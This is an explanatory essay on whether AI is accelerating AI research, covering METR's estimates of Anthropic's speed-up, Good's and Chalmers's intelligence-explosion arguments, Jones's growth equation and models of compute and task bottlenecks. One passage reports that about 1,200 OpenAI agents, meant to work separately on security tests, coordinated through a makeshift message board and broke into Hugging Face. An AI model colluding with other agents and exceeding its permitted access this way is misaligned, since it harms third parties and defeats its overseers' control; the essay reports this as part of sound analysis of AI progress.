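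According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August, the company said its models had not reached that point.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, and thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of this reasoning, so readers can't check it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

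Anthropic's faster progress could have other causes. Naam notes that the company was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but its figures show a smaller change. On its version of the index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The evidence that Anthropic's scores have risen faster is therefore much stronger than the public evidence that AI is the main reason.

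Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave far higher estimates of their own productivity, averaging about 12 times what it would be without AI. If they were right, most of the extra work either contributed little to better models or had to wait for something else, such as experiments. But they may have overestimated. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and wrote in its review of the company's February risk report (2026) that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

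The 26% figure doesn't show how large the speed-up is either. The formula for equal, sequential tasks gives a maximum speed-up of 1.35 from that figure, while METR estimates 2. The estimate can exceed that maximum because much of the gain comes from people using AI as an assistant in work they still direct.

METR's result is also evidence about whether each improvement makes the next one quicker. Plotted over time, Anthropic's scores follow a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line means the horizon is growing exponentially, and a steeper line means faster exponential growth. If each improvement made the next one quicker, the line would keep getting steeper.

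METR thinks AI's contribution to AI research has grown over time, and estimates of Anthropic's speed-up from AI have risen from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9 within a couple of months. But Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* attributes the last increase to including newer internal models, and all three estimates fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

### Doing research and judging it

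AI systems sometimes beat human experts at research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did. Another automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops usually accept papers more readily than the main conference does.

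The evidence on how well AI systems judge research is more mixed. Chan and colleagues also report that in some situations AI systems are better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

However, METR's staff did not find the tests that models designed for them useful. According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff also think they are better than agents at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

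How much judgement an agent needs depends on how easily it can check its ideas. If a program can score each attempt, the agent can keep what works, as AlphaEvolve does. An agent with poor judgement can make up for it by trying hundreds of ideas if each test takes little time and compute. It can't do this when testing an idea properly means training a large model, which can take three months or more.

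*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a project led by researchers at Princeton that tested agents on research in which they had to choose their own direction. The researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The experts who had written the papers rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

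Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. But Epoch AI also found that no model it tested met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### Whether the loop runs without people

People were involved in all the work behind these figures. AI is helping to build better AI at both companies, which meets the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, but people choose what to work on and which results to trust. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output.

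Most of the central ideas still come from people. When OpenAI's researchers named the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, they credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

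People also stopped part of the loop in July, when OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It had discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, had coordinated through a makeshift message board and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

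OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. To reach that goal, agents would have to become much better at deciding which tasks are worth defining. Many of OpenAI's researchers think they are still better at this than the agents, but one had no confidence that they would stay better for long.

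## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its growth equation

An automated AI researcher of the kind OpenAI wants to build would presumably speed up AI research. People who predict an intelligence explosion go further and claim that progress would keep getting faster. Their argument dates from the 1960s, and later authors have turned it into an equation whose terms researchers can try to measure.

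### Good's argument

I. J. Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later authors date to 1965 or 1966, takes only a few sentences:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
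4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. According to Gizmodo, people often leave out that condition when they quote him. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

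Good left step (4) mostly implicit, and the philosopher David Chalmers fills it in. If people built the first machine, it is a machine that people can design. A designer better than people could therefore build something better than the first machine, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

Step (5) is harder to justify, because each machine in a series can be better than the last while the total improvement stays small. A feedback loop doesn't guarantee an explosion either. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips without setting one off.

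### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument more carefully, with three levels of intelligence:

1. There will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as the average person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
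4. So there will be AI++.

He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters" because a war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop people or machines from building what they can build.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build AI. Copying a human brain in software might not lead to AI+, since a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

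The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and gives an example of how it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, even infinitely many generations would raise intelligence by only about 21% (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21). If every generation gained 10%, the 25th would be more than ten times as intelligent as the starting point.

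Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who was a somewhat better designer than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. This shows that a better designer can achieve much more from the same starting point. It is weaker evidence about a long series of designers, because each one starts after the previous ones have made the easier discoveries.

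The thesis also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers accepts that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that roughly match our intuitions. He also offers a version that replaces intelligence with an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. If programming ability exploded, other abilities would follow only as far as they were linked to it, so science might get much better while politics got no wiser.

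A journal published 26 responses to the paper. In his reply, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis.

### Solomonoff's speed explosion

An older argument, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), does not require any increase in intelligence. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems that match human designers do this work on those computers, each doubling also doubles the speed at which they think. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so the speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

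This is singular growth. Physical limits would eventually stop it, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human brains are close to them.

The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The modern equation allows later doublings to take more.

### Deriving the equation

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain how technology improves across a whole economy:

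dA/dt = δ × L^a × A^(1−b)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The level of technology; for AI, how much research each chip can do |
| dA/dt | How fast A is rising |
| δ | Research productivity |
| L | The amount of research labour |
| a | How much extra labour helps; below 1, some of it duplicates other work |
| b | How quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises |

If *a* is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same things.

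Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to L^a / A^b. If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. Jones explained steady growth by arguing that better technology had supported a larger population, which included more researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, C. The amount of labour is then the number of chips multiplied by how much research each one can do:

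L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^a × A^(1+a−b)

Since δ and C are fixed, this has the form dA/dt = kA^p, with growth exponent p = 1 + a − b. Better software now adds labour, which raises the exponent by *a*, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers it by *b*. Growth is exponential if *a* and *b* are equal, slower than exponential if *b* is larger, and singular if *a* is larger, meaning that A becomes infinite in finite time.

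In Solomonoff's example, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. No work is duplicated and ideas never get harder to find, so the exponent is 2.

Ord points out that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. The equation also assumes that enough researchers can make up for any lack of talent. Tadepalli objects that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

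### Three cases

In this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months:

| | a − b = −0.1 | a = b | a − b = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.07 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 11 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Doublings after three years | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Doublings after seven years | 10 | 14 | 40 |
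| Infinite in the model? | Never | Never | After about 7.5 years |

When *a* exceeds *b* by 0.1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and all the doublings together take 0.5 / (1 − 0.933), or about 7.5 years. When *b* exceeds *a* by 0.1, A never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

After three years, the cases differ by only one or two doublings, which an error in measuring AI progress could easily hide. After seven years, the singular case is 26 doublings ahead of the exponential one, a factor of about 67 million.

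Exponential growth requires *a* and *b* to be exactly equal, a condition economists call a "knife edge". This model gives no reason to expect them to be equal, which is a problem for anyone who predicts that AGI would improve itself exponentially. People might still keep growth close to exponential on purpose, by slowing AI research when it seemed too fast and encouraging it when it seemed too slow.

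Some definitions of "intelligence explosion" exclude exponential growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, uses the term only for growth in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

In this equation, every exponent above 1 makes growth infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, as when dA/dt is A × log(A) instead of a power of A. Nobody knows which formula fits AI research best, so evidence that progress is speeding up would not be enough to show that it would become infinite at a finite date.

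### Estimating the returns to software research

No one can measure *a* and *b* for research done entirely by AI, because such research doesn't exist yet. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, instead used the history of human research to estimate the returns to software research. These returns are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

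The returns equal *a*/*b*. To see why, suppose research labour doubles every year while software grows at a steady percentage rate. That rate is proportional to L^a / A^b, so the ratio must stay constant. Each year L^a rises by a factor of 2^a, so A^b must rise by the same factor, which takes *a*/*b* doublings of A. Cumulative effort also doubles every year, so each doubling of effort brings *a*/*b* doublings of software. Returns above 1 therefore mean *a* is greater than *b*, which is the condition for singular growth.

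Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The threshold is twice as many papers, because the number of AIs also doubles each time.

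To estimate the real returns, they compared how fast software had improved with how fast research effort had grown. For algorithms in general, the median improvement was 28% a year on large problems. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, so the returns were roughly 28/7, or 4. Eth and Davidson call the assumptions behind this figure questionable. The other estimates come from more careful work by the research group Epoch AI:

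| Field | Returns |
|---|---:|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant field. Epoch AI measured effort in it by counting the people who published papers, and gave a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate also concerns the computing power needed to train a system, while the equation depends on how many AI researchers a chip can run.

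Eth and Davidson thought these figures missed much of the progress in AI. Improvements made after the main training, such as better harnesses, and new capabilities might each raise the returns by up to a factor of two, so their best guess was between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power had grown throughout the period but would be fixed in the scenario they were studying.

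That range covers all three cases in the equation. It makes a software intelligence explosion plausible, and it leaves a slowdown plausible too.

Progress could be very fast at first even if it then slowed. If the first doubling took a month and the returns were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times better in just under a year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to recent progress from software and chips combined. If the returns were 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

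### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, turns these ideas into a forecast. It considers what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research at a company, if the number of chips stayed fixed and people never paused the work:

| AI progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
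|---|---:|---:|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

For comparison, GPT-2 and ChatGPT came out about three years apart.

The simulation begins with a one-off speed-up when AI replaces the researchers. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because much of the work would overlap and experiments need chips.

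The returns then determine whether progress accelerates further. Davidson and Houlden reach their median in several steps:

| Adjustment | Returns afterwards |
|---|---:|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't discover ideas that need more chips | 1.7 |
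| Ideas get harder to find before full automation | 1.2 |

A median of 1.2 is just above the threshold, and small changes in the steps would remove the difference. For example, the first adjustment doubles the estimate. Davidson and Houlden chose that factor as a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the same steps would give a median of about 1.0.

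Even if the median is right, acceleration would be gentle at first. The median corresponds to *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.25 in the growth equation, so each doubling would take about 97% as long as the last. Davidson and Houlden also assume that returns fall steadily as software approaches its limits, so in their median case progress speeds up for a while and then slows down.

The three years of progress in the 60% forecast could happen in one year without an explosion, through a single lasting speed-up in software progress. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that pace, one year would contain eight years' worth. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so this would equal four years of AI progress overall. Ten years of progress in one would require software to improve 20 times as fast on average, which would take an unusually large initial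 speed-up or a long period of acceleration.

How long acceleration could last depends on how much software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient after full automation. They base this partly on how much less computation a human brain seems to need, and partly on guesses about how far a learning system could surpass a brain. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

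### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that none of this justifies expecting an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI might approach the human level, but he doubts that its intelligence would grow as the claim predicts.

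One of Thorstad's objections concerns the burden of proof. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers growth like this so unlikely at the outset that advocates need very strong evidence for it, not just a few suggestive considerations.

People who argue for an intelligence explosion also have to show that fast growth would last. In 1960, researchers fitted a singular growth curve, which reaches infinity in a finite time, to data on the world's population. On that curve, the population would become infinite by 2026. The fit was good at the time, but birth rates later fell, and the population is now about eight billion.

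Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find in almost every field:

- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep computer chips improving at the same rate rose 18-fold.

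These examples are a serious problem for Good, whose argument doesn't mention the difficulty of later improvements. They are less of a problem for the growth equation, which already includes that difficulty as *b*. The equation's result depends on whether *b* is larger than *a*, and ideas can get much harder to find even when it isn't.

The chip example supports the opposite conclusion. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research increased 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so the returns were about 5, far above the threshold. Eth and Davidson report hardware returns between 5 and 7, though they think these figures may be too high. Much of the extra spending went on more expensive experiments, which additional AI researchers could not have replaced.

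The examples of drugs and farming support Thorstad's argument better. Davidson and Houlden accept that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and they lowered their estimate partly because software might come to resemble those fields.

Thorstad's demand for evidence of lasting growth is harder to answer. Chalmers notes that his argument doesn't need intelligence to grow forever, and that a limited number of steps, perhaps 100, could be enough to reach superintelligence. Eth and Davidson add that humans are probably just the first species clever enough to do science, so there is no reason to expect a limit slightly above our level. Both replies allow for a long period of growth, but neither shows that the returns would stay above 1 throughout it. The historical data can't show this either, because they come from software far less advanced than the systems in question.

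It also matters which quantity is growing. Thorstad discusses a claim that AI became 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years, and asks what "intelligence" could mean if this is true. Doubling every two years for 50 years gives almost exactly that number, so the claim amounts to treating intelligence as proportional to computing power. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by counting a software improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. Their forecast is therefore about research output, and a thousandfold increase in that output need not produce a system a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

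## What limits the speed of self-improvement

The growth equation leaves out some obvious obstacles. Its only input is labour, but AI researchers also need chips for experiments. It treats every improvement as speeding up research immediately, but a new model can take months to train. The version for AI also assumes that AI already does all the research. Economists and other researchers have modelled these limits, mostly to find out whether they would prevent a software intelligence explosion, one driven by better software alone while the number of chips stays fixed.

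### Compute for experiments

Researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of those researchers might have to wait to run experiments. How much the added researchers would help depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, a standard formula gives the speed of research:

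Speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the speed is the square root of compute × labour. Here is what happens if a company adds labour but keeps its compute at 1:

| Labour | Speed if σ = 0.5 | Speed if σ = 1 | Speed if σ = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ = 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the speed of the company's research, but if σ = 2, adding researchers can increase the speed without limit.

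Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to the growth equation. If σ is above 1, the condition for singular growth is still that *a*, which measures how much extra labour helps, exceeds *b*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off, and growth becomes singular only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

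One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halves, companies use about six times as much per employee. On this evidence, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

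Whitfill and Wu then tried a model that counts experiments instead of compute. To learn something useful about its next large model, a company may need an experiment that is nearly as large, so experiments cost more as models grow. Counted this way, experiments became more expensive relative to pay, yet companies spent a growing share of their research money on them, which suggests that extra staff could not replace them. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10 with this model. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

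The same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, therefore support opposite conclusions and are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant at every company, which is a serious problem because the model is supposed to measure the effect of that number.

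The compute model has better data but fails a basic check. If the model is right, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't change its estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate completely. Whitfill and Wu say that their other checks gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the complements side.

Tom Davidson had answered an earlier version of the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, software progress could never go more than about six times as fast as today on the same chips. Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that it applies:

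- Estimates like this usually come from roughly twofold changes in labour per machine, whereas AI might multiply research labour by a thousand or more.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.
- Industries take years to reorganise around extra labour, but fast AI researchers might need only days or weeks.
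- More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the number of experiments need not stay fixed.

A sceptic could reply that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them because the largest training runs grow too. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from much smaller experiments. He also points out that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were a strict bottleneck, progress should have slowed.

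Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether small experiments can show what will work at large scale. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models. But the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains at high levels of training compute and relatively small gains at low levels, so researchers could easily undervalue a similar idea if they tested it only in small experiments.

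Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible. Someone who expects a bottleneck would dispute that premise. At σ = 0.83 the ceiling is about 32 times today's speed, and Davidson thinks a bottleneck this weak would matter little early in an explosion. The formula suggests it would matter somewhat, since with a thousand times as much labour, research would go about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83, compared with 32 times at σ = 1.

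He gives a 10% to 40% chance that a software intelligence explosion happens despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. A range this wide seems right, given how little anyone has measured. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, which could show more directly how well researchers do with less compute.

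*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists data and training compute among the other inputs that could run short. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can make up for this by learning from their own attempts, because a program can check the answers, but feedback is slower and more expensive in fields such as biology.

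### The time each cycle takes

AI improves in steps that can each take months or years, which Ord says the growth equation misses. He explains this with the example of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. The sound rises into a howl in steps, though the rise seems smooth, because it has to travel from the speaker to the microphone before it gets louder again. If the two were 30 metres apart, each step would last about a tenth of a second. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the *generation time*.

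If an AI's ability A starts at 1 and each three-month cycle adds A² to it, A reaches 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the first year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite. In the continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A² with time measured in cycles, A becomes infinite after three months.

The same thing happens with any fixed generation time. Only a limited number of cycles can finish before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A can't be infinite on that date, even if it doubles in less and less time. In the example, the fourth cycle multiplies A by 43, which is more than five doublings in three months. People who track only the doubling time could therefore mistake this growth for singular growth.

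For A to become infinite by a particular date, infinitely many cycles have to fit in before it. Ord shows that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

- The generation times, added together for all cycles, have a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps.
- The gains, added together for all cycles, have no upper limit.

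It isn't enough for the generation time to approach zero, as these examples show:

| How long the cycles take | 10 cycles | 100 cycles | All cycles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 12 months | 10 years | 100 years | Forever |
| 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the number of the cycle) | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | Forever |
| 12 months, then 10% less each time | 6.5 years | 10 years | 10 years |

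Only the 10% pattern can produce singular growth, although the pattern that starts with cycles of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months stays ahead of it for over 12,000 cycles. The 10% pattern does so even if every cycle adds the same fixed amount to A, or if the gains shrink, as long as their total has no limit. Ord concludes that singular growth depends almost entirely on shorter cycles, not bigger improvements.

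This means that most growth that is faster than exponential will not be singular. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A. To find out whether an equation like this reaches infinity, one adds up the time A needs for each small gain:

Time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting value of A to infinity

Here f(A) is the right-hand side of the growth equation. If f(A) = A², the total time starting from A = 1 is 1. If f(A) = A log A, the total time is infinite, because the time needed to reach level A grows as log(log A), which increases very slowly but without limit.

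In this equation, A squares itself at regular intervals. If it takes a year to go from 10 to 100, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and ten million billion after four. That is extraordinarily fast, but A never becomes infinite. Growth might follow this pattern if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total rose, because they could use one another's findings.

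In models that use smooth equations, growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time occurs only in a narrow range of cases. If the model instead has improvement cycles with a minimum length, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind.

Ord thinks it is very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print circuits on the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving pre-training takes months. An agent can redesign its own harness, the code around its language model, in seconds, but the harness is only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Ord therefore expects a loop that changes only the harness to run out of improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine was such a loop, since it rewrote the code around a language model that stayed the same.

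For software, large training runs, which can take months, are probably the main source of delay. But Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms could keep making training runs and experiments faster. However, a company that doubles training efficiency can either train the same model in half the time or train a stronger one in the same time, and only the first option shortens the cycle. Companies could also improve one model repeatedly through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this could go.

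If generation time reached a floor of one month and each cycle brought a 20% gain, A would grow about ninefold every year. That is exponential growth. Ord finds this kind of pattern plausible and describes how an explosion might unfold:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a roughly exponential rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
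3. The cycles can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Improvements run out, and progress levels off.

This is a better argument for exponential self-improvement than the growth equation, which gives exponential growth only if *a* and *b* are exactly equal. But it relies on a constant percentage gain per cycle. If ideas got harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them, each percentage gain would be smaller than the last, and growth would be slower than exponential.

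Progress could also level off long before AI reached any ultimate limit of intelligence. Training data might not cover some skills, or neural networks might turn out to be a poor design compared with one nobody has invented yet. Ord warns that some measures could hide such a plateau. For example, a system's time horizon could rise to infinity if it became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested, even if it still couldn't learn continually.

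### Tasks AI can't do

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that any number of mediocre researchers could replace a few brilliant ones. His model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency.

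The tasks are complements, so the ones only people can do hold back the rest. If AI does a share *s* of them, then even with unlimited compute for AI labour, research output can't exceed this multiple of what people would produce alone:

Ceiling = 1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well one research task can make up for another. If it is 0, the formula is the same as the maximum speed-up for sequential tasks. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, so Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an earlier model of AI and the economy. The choice makes a great difference:

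| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 130,000 |

If AI becomes more efficient without learning enough new tasks, it does its own tasks with less and less compute, but people still have to do the rest, and their work limits the speed of research. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, that limit rises, but the company has no more AI labour than before. Chips that could run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers still run 1,000, and the company has to spread them over more work.

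Tadepalli shows that a software intelligence explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. When cumulative research effort doubles:

- efficiency must more than double, which means that efficiency returns are above 1
- the ceiling set by human-only tasks must more than double, which means that capability returns are above 1

The slower kind eventually determines whether progress speeds up. In this model, an explosion can happen even if AI doesn't do every research task, as long as the share done by humans shrinks quickly enough.

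He estimates efficiency returns by comparing growth rates. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, according to an average of four estimates, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has therefore doubled about 1.07 times for each doubling of staff.

He measures capability by METR's time horizons. If AI can do every research task up to a certain length, a longer horizon means it can do a larger share of the work. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. After removing the horizon growth that came from more training compute, he gets capability returns of 3.45, which means that doubling research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

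Both estimates are very uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence and on data from past AI development. He has greater confidence that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

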